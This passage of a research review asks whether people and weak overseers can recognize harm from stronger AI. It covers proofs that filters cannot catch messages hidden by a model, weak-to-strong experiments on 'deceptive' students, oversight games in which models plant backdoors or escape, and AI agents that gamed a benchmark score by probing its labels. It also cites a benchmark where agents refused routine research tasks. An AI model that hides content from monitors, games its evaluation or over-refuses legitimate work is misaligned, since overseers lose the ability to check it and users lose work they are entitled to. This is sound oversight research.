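Ball and colleagues have a decent reply to the charge that their models are contrived. A regulator, or anyone else outside the company that built a model, may need a filter that works whatever is inside the model, so a single bad model is a legitimate counterexample. They add that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a flaw that experts had once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The reply is less persuasive for a developer who trained the model and can study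 its internals.

In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Theorem 1 doesn't establish this, because it covers only filters that are much faster than the model. If ε is 1/2, a value chosen here for illustration, a model that takes a trillion steps defeats filters that take far fewer than a million. A filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model would take 100 billion, well outside the theorem's range. That filter might also fail if squaring has no shortcut, but proving it would require a stronger result.

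In practice, filters are often much smaller than the models they guard. Llama Guard 4 has around 12 billion weights, far fewer than leading chatbots. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although cleverly designed inputs might fool that filter too.

Both theorems assume that the overseer can't see the model's internals. An inspector who could study the internals of M′ might find the mechanism for opening puzzles, and Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to models' weights. They don't prove that this access would be enough, and researchers still struggle to interpret weights.

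Finally, the theorems depend on the unproved assumption that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who doesn't know p and q. Proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, the common belief that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check. If P equaled NP, anyone could quickly find p and q and use the sender's method. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Cryptographers have done little theoretical work on the inherently sequential functions behind these puzzles, according to Guan and Montgomery's *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*.

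AI systems overturned or weakened several related beliefs in the autumn of 2026, so it is reasonable to ask whether this assumption is still safe. In October, OpenAI published a proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis, which was that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Ball and colleagues don't rely on the hypothesis, and Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general.

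Anthropic then published a new quantum attack on encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points, along with three papers that support the security of such encryption. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumors of a break in RSA, an older system that also depends on products of two primes, were false. The lattice results could affect some newer time-lock puzzles but not the one in the proof, which a large enough quantum computer would break anyway.

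Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed a separate discovery that affects encryption now in use but had declined to identify the algorithms. It is therefore unknown whether the discovery affects time-lock puzzles.

Even if someone found a shortcut for squaring, overseers would not gain much. Ball and colleagues also consider a user and a model that share a secret in advance. If the secret is as long as the message, the user can hide one message from every filter, and the proof does not rely on any unproved assumption. Also, most of the harms people worry about, such as bad advice or slow manipulation, don't involve encryption.

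### Harm that no procedure can decide

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reach an even broader conclusion through a different argument. They ask whether any procedure could decide, for every text a model reads or writes, whether it is permissible. Some of those texts are computer programs, and whether a program is permissible depends on what it does when it runs.

Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, applies to this kind of decision when the overseer judges a program instead of a language model. A program's behavior here means the set of inputs it accepts. Unless the overseer permits every possible behavior or none, no procedure can decide, for every program, from its text whether its behavior is permitted.

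No procedure can always recognize damaging programs. For any program A, we can write a second program that runs A and then deletes the user's files if A stops. Since the second program does damage only if A stops, a procedure that could always recognize damaging programs could also tell whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. But they argue that checking what programs do is also hard in practice, as the long struggle to detect computer viruses shows.

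Undecidability is also less of a problem for an overseer who can refuse any program they can't verify. In the example, a reviewer can't always work out whether the command to delete the files will ever run. But they can see the command in the code, and most people would refuse the program as soon as they saw it.

Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a text counts as forbidden whenever its reader could decode it into something forbidden. Almost any text could be a coded version of a forbidden one, so an overseer who has no idea which codes the reader knows must forbid everything or nothing. The argument shows that harm can depend on what the reader knows as well as on the text. For policy, though, it mostly shows that the definition is unworkable, because even a weather report would count as forbidden. The argument also covers only the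 model's outputs, and an overseer who reads the user's requests may notice when the user asks for an answer in code.

They also point out that a person can assemble something harmful from answers that are each harmless, so an overseer who judges answers one at a time can approve all of them and still miss the harm.

### What such proofs can say about people

The filters in these theorems are algorithms, but the results on time-lock puzzles should apply to people too, at least if a person's thinking is equivalent to a limited amount of computation. Expertise in chemistry or medicine doesn't help anyone factor a 600-digit number, so specialists would fail, and so would an assisted team unless it had enough computing time to solve the puzzle. No realistic level of competence is therefore enough to recognize every harm that a system could conceal.

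This refutes only an extreme version of the view that human judgment is sufficient. Defenders of the view usually claim that people can recognize *most* serious harms, which is compatible with a proof that some undetectable harm could exist.

People also have options that the filters lack. In Theorems 1 and 4, the filter can only pass or reject what it reads. Ball and colleagues extend their results to filters that rewrite prompts, but only if the hidden message can survive the rewriting, and no known technique for hiding messages survives every edit. A human overseer can ask for a simpler answer, try a plan on a small scale or demand to see the model's internals. None of these methods is guaranteed to work, and a small trial doesn't help if the harm takes ten years to appear, but proofs about filters don't show that these methods fail.

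The theorems could also make human oversight look better than it is. They describe what would defeat even an excellent judge, but real reviewers are often tired, rushed or working outside their field. Selection for passing review will favor whatever these reviewers overlook, which may be something as simple as a wrong dose on page nine. We can't use theorems about time-lock puzzles to estimate how often reviewers miss such errors.

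## Experiments in which weak models teach strong ones about harm

Experiments can show how often a real overseer's mistakes end up in the model it trains, which proofs about filters can't. Several teams have run weak-to-strong experiments on harm labeling, using a small model in place of the human overseer.

### Measuring what the student recovers

Researchers usually report performance gap recovered (PGR), which they calculate from three scores on the same test:

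PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when researchers train it on correct labels. If the supervisor labels 70% of the test answers correctly, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 80%, then PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

PGR weighs all mistakes equally. On a test of 1,000 answers, this supervisor makes 300 mistakes and the student makes 200. The student may have corrected 100 careless slips and repeated every mistake that came from a gap in the supervisor's knowledge, and those could easily be the mistakes that matter for harmlessness.

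In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

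The results were much worse for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train for harmlessness. PGR was usually around 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones on the language tasks, even though all of them were trained to imitate their supervisors.

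### Students trained on harm labels

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) applied the method directly to harm in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. They used GPT-2 small as the supervisor and GPT-2 medium as the student, both tiny models from 2019. The task was to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, using 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts.

The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling 86.3%, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.18. Ye and colleagues also trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their labels by vote. The student's score rose to 75.4%, but PGR fell to 0.17 because the supervisors had improved too. Ye and colleagues had used ChatGPT to write extra safe prompts, so the models may have partly learned to recognize ChatGPT's style.

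In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues used Perspective API, an automated scorer, to measure how toxic the models' own writing was. The average score (lower is better) was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. By the formula, PGR is 0.037 / 0.059, or about 0.63. The paper prints 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained. The student did well, but people have little trouble judging this kind of harm, because insults are visible in the text.

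In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, to pick the more harmless of two answers to a prompt. The prompts and answers came from CAI-Harmless, a dataset from the Constitutional AI project. Student models performed better when their supervisors were better at the task.

Even the weakest models did well. Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million weights, picked the right answer 92.45% of the time after training on 4,000 correct labels, and the smallest GPT-2 did so 90.95% of the time. The task therefore probably requires very little understanding of harm. A student could also improve on these scores by less than ten percentage points.

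When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, for longer on labels from the smallest, its accuracy fell below that supervisor's 90.95%. They also proved that, roughly, a student's error can't differ from its supervisor's by more than a constant times the square root of their disagreement. This helps explain why copying is a problem, since a student can be much better than its supervisor only if the two disagree a lot, and training reduces that disagreement.

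Another, more optimistic theorem of theirs shows that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. One assumption is that the student has already learned, before it sees any of the supervisor's labels, an internal description of the world from which the correct rule is easy to extract. That is plausible for insults and bank robberies but much less clear for harms that nobody has described, so the theorem can't settle the dispute about those harms.

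### What happens where the supervisor is unsure

Developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and these goals sometimes conflict. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether the student then gives up harmlessness in cases the supervisor understands, where it could notice, or in cases the supervisor doesn't understand.

The first student models were trained on a weak model's labels for CAI-Harmless. Others were trained on the same labels together with a conflicting goal. In one version, the conflicting goal came from 4,000 examples of helpful answers. In a cruder version, the training directly rewarded harmful choices whenever the student already favored one.

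The "deception score" starts from the cases that the first student judged correctly and the second got wrong. It is the share of these cases that the strong model, but not the weak one, answers correctly with at least 75% confidence after each is trained on correct labels. If the conflicting goal causes 100 new mistakes and only the strong model meets that threshold in 30 of them, the score is 0.3.

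In the first set of experiments, with GPT-2 models and somewhat larger OPT models, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher and some exceeded 0.5. The scores rose as the gap between supervisor and student grew. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models, including Llama 3.

They treat any positive score as evidence of deception, which is too generous because even randomly distributed new mistakes would include some in cases that only the strong model can judge correctly, and a stronger student can judge more such cases. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the number of such cases, so the mistakes do seem to concentrate there. But this could happen without deception. The supervisor's labels are probably less consistent where it has low confidence, so a competing goal may have more influence on the student in those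 cases.

The result is worrying even if the model intends nothing. A developer who rewards helpfulness could still end up with a model that is less harmless in areas where its overseers are not competent. Yang and colleagues tried training the student only on labels that were both correct and confident, but this didn't help. Training a middle-sized model first and having it teach the largest one lowered the scores somewhat.

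Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for similar failures without adding a conflicting goal. A Llama model with 3 billion weights supervised one with 8 billion. The data came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two collections of paired answers with human labels for harm. Osooli and colleagues trained each model either by having it imitate preferred answers or by reinforcement learning against a preference model, which gives four combinations per dataset.

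A model's confidence score, from 0 to 1, compares how likely the model is to write each of the two answers. A score of 1 means the model strongly favors the answer people preferred, 0.5 means it is undecided, and anything below 0.5 is a mistake. "Blind-spot deception" is the share of the student's mistakes in which the student is confidently wrong (below 0.25) while the supervisor is unsure (between 0.25 and 0.75).

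They also report a broader measure that adds the cases in which the supervisor was confidently wrong. Subtracting the narrower measure from this one isolates the mistakes a student probably inherited, leaving out those it made where the supervisor gave little guidance.

| Dataset | Supervisor's training → student's training | Student confidently wrong, supervisor unsure | Both confidently wrong | Student's variance |
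|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation → imitation | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.014 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation → reinforcement | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.016 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement → imitation | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.014 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement → reinforcement | 45.7% | 2.9% | 0.088 |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation → imitation | 2.3% | 11.5% | 0.025 |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation → reinforcement | 16.2% | 7.6% | 0.041 |
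| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement → imitation | 4.0% | 9.2% | 0.025 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement → reinforcement | 7.3% | 22.7% | 0.050 |

The percentages are shares of the student's mistakes. The variance measures how much the student's confidence changes when the supervisor relabels the same material. Osooli and colleagues found that it tracked blind-spot deception more closely than the other quantities they compared. The rank correlation was 0.929, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the eight rows identically. Without the extreme 45.7% case, it was still 0.893. The researchers suggest variance as a possible early warning, but didn't test whether reducing it prevents the mistakes.

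Eight cases are very few, and two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about the extreme one. One table gives a standard deviation of 0.117 for that student's confidence scores, but the counts of confident mistakes in the other imply at least 0.16. The students were also poor judges overall, getting between 47% and 56% of the 5,000 test pairs wrong, about as many as random guessing would. These experiments therefore show little about students that really are better than their supervisors.

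Osooli and colleagues also proved a limit on the student's error:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √disagreement)²

Here each error is the average squared distance between a model's scores and the correct scores, and the disagreement is the average squared distance between the two models' scores. If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.01, the student's error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. This limit is never lower than the supervisor's error, so it restricts how much worse the student can be but can't be used to show that the student is better.

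Despite its name, blind-spot deception measures confident error, not intent, and Osooli and colleagues say that it doesn't prove the student had a strategy. An overseer can guard against some of these errors by refusing the output or asking for help when its own confidence is low. It has no such warning when both models are confidently wrong, and on HH-RLHF those cases were the more common kind in three of the four combinations.

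### AI agents look for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published a far higher PGR than any of these, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. A Qwen model with half a billion weights supervised a Qwen model with 4 billion on predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two people first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

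One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before training the strong model on them. It estimates when the weak supervisor tends to be wrong, partly from the supervisor's confidence and partly from whether the strong model's predictions before training agree with the labels.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, small enough to be noise. They attribute this to the strong model's initial judgments, which were not clear enough to correct many labels, and suspect they could have elicited clearer ones. The problem could be worse for an unfamiliar harm, about which the strong model might have no clear judgment.

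The three sets of tasks covered chat preferences, mathematics and code, and none was devoted to harm. The chat test on unfamiliar data used two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Both have safety sections, but Wen and colleagues don't say whether they used those sections and give no separate result for harm.

The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see their PGR each time. Calculating PGR requires the correct labels, which no overseer of unrecognizable harms could have. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model and kept whichever scored best. Wen and colleagues had not predicted these tricks and recommend testing the agents' methods on new datasets. The agents' best method did carry over to mathematics and code, so cheating doesn't fully explain the 0.97.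 But the result shows how fast agents can improve a method when somebody already knows the answers.

### Varying the gap between judge and judged

Other researchers keep the overseer involved instead of training a student on its labels. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* uses a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of lay people and that of specialists. The lay people work without the specialists' help, and the specialists check the result only once the lay people are satisfied with it.

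The paper uses medical advice as its example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a great deal of nonsense. Could people with no medical training get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or textbook? A method that let them do this reliably might also help specialists oversee systems with more knowledge than they have.

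The first trial was much simpler. It used exam and reading questions, with existing answer keys instead of specialists. People with the AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did too well unaided. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84% while the other four scored 57%. The exclusions make sense because the design needs judges who lack the relevant knowledge, but they leave results from only eight people.

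Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the gap much more widely by having AI models play games against each other. One side, the Guard, tries to catch the other, the Houdini. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini in a particular game wins about 9% of the time. But a model's rating in a game can rise faster or more slowly than its general ability. Engels and colleagues took general ability from a public ranking of chatbots, fitted lines relating it to game ratings, and used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability. They also allowed oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then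 checks the next.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure, but a judge flipping a coin would get 50%. All four figures are projections from the fitted lines. In the actual matches of Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards.

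Backdoor Code is the game most relevant to harm. The Houdini changes a program so that it still passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong result on one secret input. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker Houdinis' were. This is mildly encouraging for overseers, but Engels and colleagues say the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and a real attack could be spread across many files.

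### Harms missing from the labels

In the studies of harm labels, either people supplied the labels or models applied standards they had learned from people. Workers compared the answers in HH-RLHF, researchers wrote the principles behind Constitutional AI, and Perspective API learned from people's ratings of comments. A harm that no human can recognize is therefore either missing from the dataset or labeled harmless, and better models or more data won't fix this.

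This affects the scoring as well as the training. Suppose a test has 1,000 answers, and 20 of them contain a harm that none of the labelers recognized. A student that judges every answer correctly scores 98%, while one that misses those 20 harms but judges the rest correctly scores 100%. The safer student would get a lower PGR, and comparing it with the ceiling model wouldn't reveal the mistake, since that model learned from the same labels.

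A high PGR on such data could still show that a model has learned from careless people's labels what careful people mean by harm, which would be useful wherever careful people are scarce. But this is evidence about overseers whose judgment is worse than the best human judgment, and the dispute is also about cases where even the best human judgment is not good enough.

Burns and colleagues point out two other ways in which their experiments may be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from so much human writing. A small model's errors are odd and hard to copy, but a strong student might find human errors easy to copy. It could then learn to predict which outputs people would call harmful instead of which outputs are actually harmful.

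The second worry is that strong models have already been trained on much of what people know about the test questions. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) adds weight to this worry. Its theory and its tests on hundreds of versions of language models both indicate that a student can't surpass a weak supervisor without pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. That text includes a lot of discussion of poison, fraud and explosives but none of harms that nobody recognizes, so weak labels may only need to draw out what the student has already learned about the familiar harms.

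An experiment by Burns and colleagues provides some evidence on the other side. They used an old image classifier to supervise a stronger vision model that had learned from pictures without labels. The stronger model still did much better than the classifier, so a model can surpass its supervisor on categories that nobody had named for it. But people recognize these categories easily, and the researchers had correct labels for scoring the model's answers.

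### Designs that would come closer

The simplest improvement is to replace the weak models with less capable people, so that the strong model learns from labels that contain human errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. To study harm, researchers could train a strong model on lay raters' labels for answers about chemistry or medicine, then score it against specialists' labels. Expert-labeled datasets of dangerous knowledge would make this possible. The experiment would show whether the model recognizes harms that its supervisors missed, but it would include only harms that specialists can recognize.

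Experiments with planted harms can go further, because researchers know a harm is there even when no rater can find it. In Backdoor Code, the secret input proves that the flaw exists even if every Guard misses it. Researchers could combine this with weak-to-strong training by hiding flaws in programs and having lay raters, specialists and assisted teams each label the programs without knowing where the flaws are. They would then train a separate student on each group's labels and test all three on new programs with hidden flaws. If a student caught flaws that even the assisted teams could not find, that would be direct evidence that models can stay harmless where human judgment fails. The drawback is that somebody has to think of each flaw, so the planted flaws may not resemble those a strong model would introduce.

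Researchers could avoid that drawback by using harms that came to light late. They could collect software changes that experienced reviewers had approved, including some that turned out years later to contain serious security holes. They could then train a student on the reviewers' original verdicts and score it on what people have learned since. The student's pre-training data would have to end before anyone found the holes, or the student might remember them. Changes with undiscovered holes would still count as harmless, so the scores would be imperfect. But some of the training labels would be wrong because competent people had looked at a real harm and missed it.

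It would also help to test the student's judgment under the optimization pressure of real training. Burns and colleagues propose using a preference model trained on weak labels as the reward in reinforcement learning, to see whether it stays accurate. A preference model that is right about 95% of ordinary answers might do much worse once another model has trained against it for weeks and found the answers it wrongly rewards.

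## Expert tests of dual-use knowledge: who can tell what is harmful?

Scoring models against specialists' labels relies on the assumption that specialists can recognize harm. Dual-use knowledge is a hard test of that assumption, because the same facts can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Researchers have measured how much novices, experts and AI systems know about risky biology. In 2026, cryptographers had to assess several attacks on encryption that AI systems had discovered.

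### Knowledge of biology

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI helps people with little experience of biology answer hard questions about it. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico") and involved no laboratory work. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it. Everyone could search the internet. The tasks came from eight test sets, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

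One of these sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Novices without AI got 5.1% of the questions right, experts got 22.2%, and novices with AI got 27.7%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

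The scores are low partly because one mistake makes the whole question wrong. If mistakes were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get all six statements in a question right only about 22% of the time (0.78^6). The experts therefore knew a good deal more than their scores suggest.

On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3%, experts 31.0% and novices without AI 10.4%. In molecular biology, experts outscored novices with AI by 32.5% to 25.3%, but AI alone scored 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 result from Götting and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the virology test, even within their own sub-areas. Models have improved a lot since o3, so the gap is probably wider now.

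An unaided lay rater can't check whether an answer about virology is correct. A lay rater with a chatbot can answer more of the questions than an expert, but is then relying on the same kind of system that needs judging. The novices were also overconfident: when they said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. This weakens the idea that novice reviewers can stay safe by refusing whatever they don't understand.

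The implications for specialists are less clear. Zhang and colleagues write that "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance", but their study tested whether experts could answer questions, not whether they could recognize danger, which often takes less knowledge. A virologist who can't work out why an experiment failed will still know that nobody should help a stranger make a virus spread more easily.

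The extra knowledge matters when the overseer must judge how much an answer would help someone do harm. Even a correct answer may not help much in practice. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues in which novices attempted virology-related procedures in a real laboratory. AI models from mid-2025 gave them no statistically significant advantage overall, though there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Two careful studies of roughly the same generation of models give quite different impressions of how dangerous the models' knowledge was.

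### Where experts draw the line

BioTIER itself is a test of which biological requests AI models refuse. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 requests and sorted them by risk:

- 249 concern catastrophic harm, and models should refuse them for nearly everyone.
- 149 concern legitimate research with notable potential for misuse, which verified scientists should be able to discuss.
- 144 are safe to answer, including general questions about risky topics.

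Experts reviewed each BioTIER request in three rounds, and it stayed in only if they reached a consensus. Specialists can evidently agree on hundreds of cases. But because the disputed requests were removed, we can't use BioTIER to estimate how often experts disagree about danger. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds involve subjective judgment.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) labels requests using official lists instead of expert votes. It contains 47 sets of three requests, and the requests in each set describe the same protein-design task with different targets. A request is labelled benign if the target is an ordinary human protein, borderline if the target comes from an organism on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens, and dual-use if it comes from an organism on the US government's list of controlled agents. Anyone who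 applies these rules will get the same labels, but the labels depend on the target, not the work's purpose.

One of the dual-use requests, for instance, asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a very similar request about a different toxin but counts it as routine because it resembles research on antivenoms. A model that refuses both requests gets credit for spotting risk on the first benchmark but is marked down for obstructing legitimate research on the second. The bacterial toxin is on the US list, but a protein that blocks either toxin could be useful in a treatment.

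Fourteen experts wrote the 107 tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are fictional requests that read like ordinary work but conceal a hazard, which usually becomes clear only after someone analyzes an attached data file. The researchers tested 16 combinations of AI model and agent software. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to filters that react to alarming words.

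A lay rater who read only the requests would probably make the same mistakes. Specialists can recognize these hazards, since specialists wrote them, but the benchmark doesn't test whether another specialist would spot one in a long queue of requests.

Greater expertise wouldn't settle every dispute either. Wintermute and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and on who is asking, and they see no consensus among developers about how much research value to give up for safety. Two virologists could agree on exactly what an answer would enable and still disagree about whether to release it. Existing datasets encode different judgments of this kind, so Mahato (2026) kept their labels separate in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* instead of pooling them.

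Mahato also tested whether AI could help with a more technical part of the job, working out what information remains in an answer after a safeguard has edited it. Three families of AI judges made 7,200 judgments, and none met the standard Mahato had set in advance. A team of biologists would still have to do much of this work.

In medicine, too, trained professionals working outside their specialty may judge harm little better than lay raters, which may be one reason the generalists in Wu and colleagues' study left out valuable suggestions from the AI. If an AI's advice omits a test that only an endocrinologist would think of, the family doctor who has to approve the advice may not see the harm. A developer can solve this problem by asking the right specialist.

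### Assessing an attack on lattice cryptography

Cryptography allows a better test of specialists, because in 2026 they had to judge knowledge that was new to them. Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers its lattice results on November 16, two weeks before publishing them. Lattice cryptography is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The new attack targets lattices with a repeating structure, which two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on.

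The first question was whether the mathematics was right. Martin reported that the proofs were machine-checked in Lean, a language in which a computer confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so cryptographers didn't have to find errors in long arguments by hand. They still had to work out what the theorems meant for real systems, which a proof checker can't do.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an expert panel, took on that job and published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results. Its main point was that an attack can be a large theoretical advance and still be useless against the systems people use.

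The attack's running time depends on n, the size of each structured block in the lattice, and on k, the number of blocks. If k stays fixed, the attack takes roughly

n^(c·log₂ n) = 2^(c·(log₂ n)²)

steps, where c is a constant. This is called quasi-polynomial time, and it grows far more slowly than exponential time as n increases. The advantage may appear only at enormous sizes, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 20 and that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps.

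| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

At the smallest size, the new attack is hopelessly slower. At the largest, it is hugely faster, though still impossible to carry out.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of size 256, and their more secure versions add blocks instead of enlarging them. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions. The older attacks need much less computation, and even they are far beyond practical reach.

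The panel used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost, though it had only two weeks. Other specialists reached the same verdict. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On December 3, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

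The specialists were much less sure what would come next. CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, but left open whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break. NIST said cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections in light of AI's progress. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

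So specialists could judge the result quickly, but not what it would lead to. CIRG responded by recommending precautions that make sense either way. It told organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace a broken scheme quickly. This is a sensible way to handle a harm that nobody can predict, but it helps only if people have time to take the precautions, since nobody can take back a published attack.

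The panel's notes contain an even better example of how hard it can be to foresee harm. They say researchers had recently used OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a result about a logic problem, to find slightly faster attacks on structured lattices for ordinary computers. A reviewer in October would have had to guess what other people would build from the refutation within weeks to flag it as a possible danger to encryption. Missing this connection did little harm because the improvement is slight, but the next one might be more serious.

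### Flaws that specialists had missed

In the lattice case, specialists understood the attack soon after they saw it, but other discoveries in 2026 show that specialists can overlook a danger for years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that NIST was considering as a standard. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic estimated that the attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team then withdrew it from consideration.

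Cryptographers study candidates like HAWK to find such flaws. They had missed this one but could recognize it once they saw it.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a more serious case in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding the methods. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

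Outside specialists could only guess at the details. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the wording of National Security Agency advice that a very common type of encryption, based on 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had the competence to assess the findings but lacked access to them.

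If a security expert had reviewed a hospital's software in 2020 and found that it used one of the affected methods correctly, the expert would have approved it, and so would almost anyone else in the field. An intelligence agency may have known about the danger, but as far as the public record shows, nobody did until AI helped to find it.

Harm that lay raters can't see is therefore common, with many examples in the biology tests. The cryptographic discoveries show that specialists can miss serious dangers too. Whether any danger is hidden from everyone can change over time, because an AI-assisted team can find more as its AI improves. We can't count the dangers that nobody has found yet. The future of the lattice attack is an open question, which is different from a harm that everyone has overlooked.

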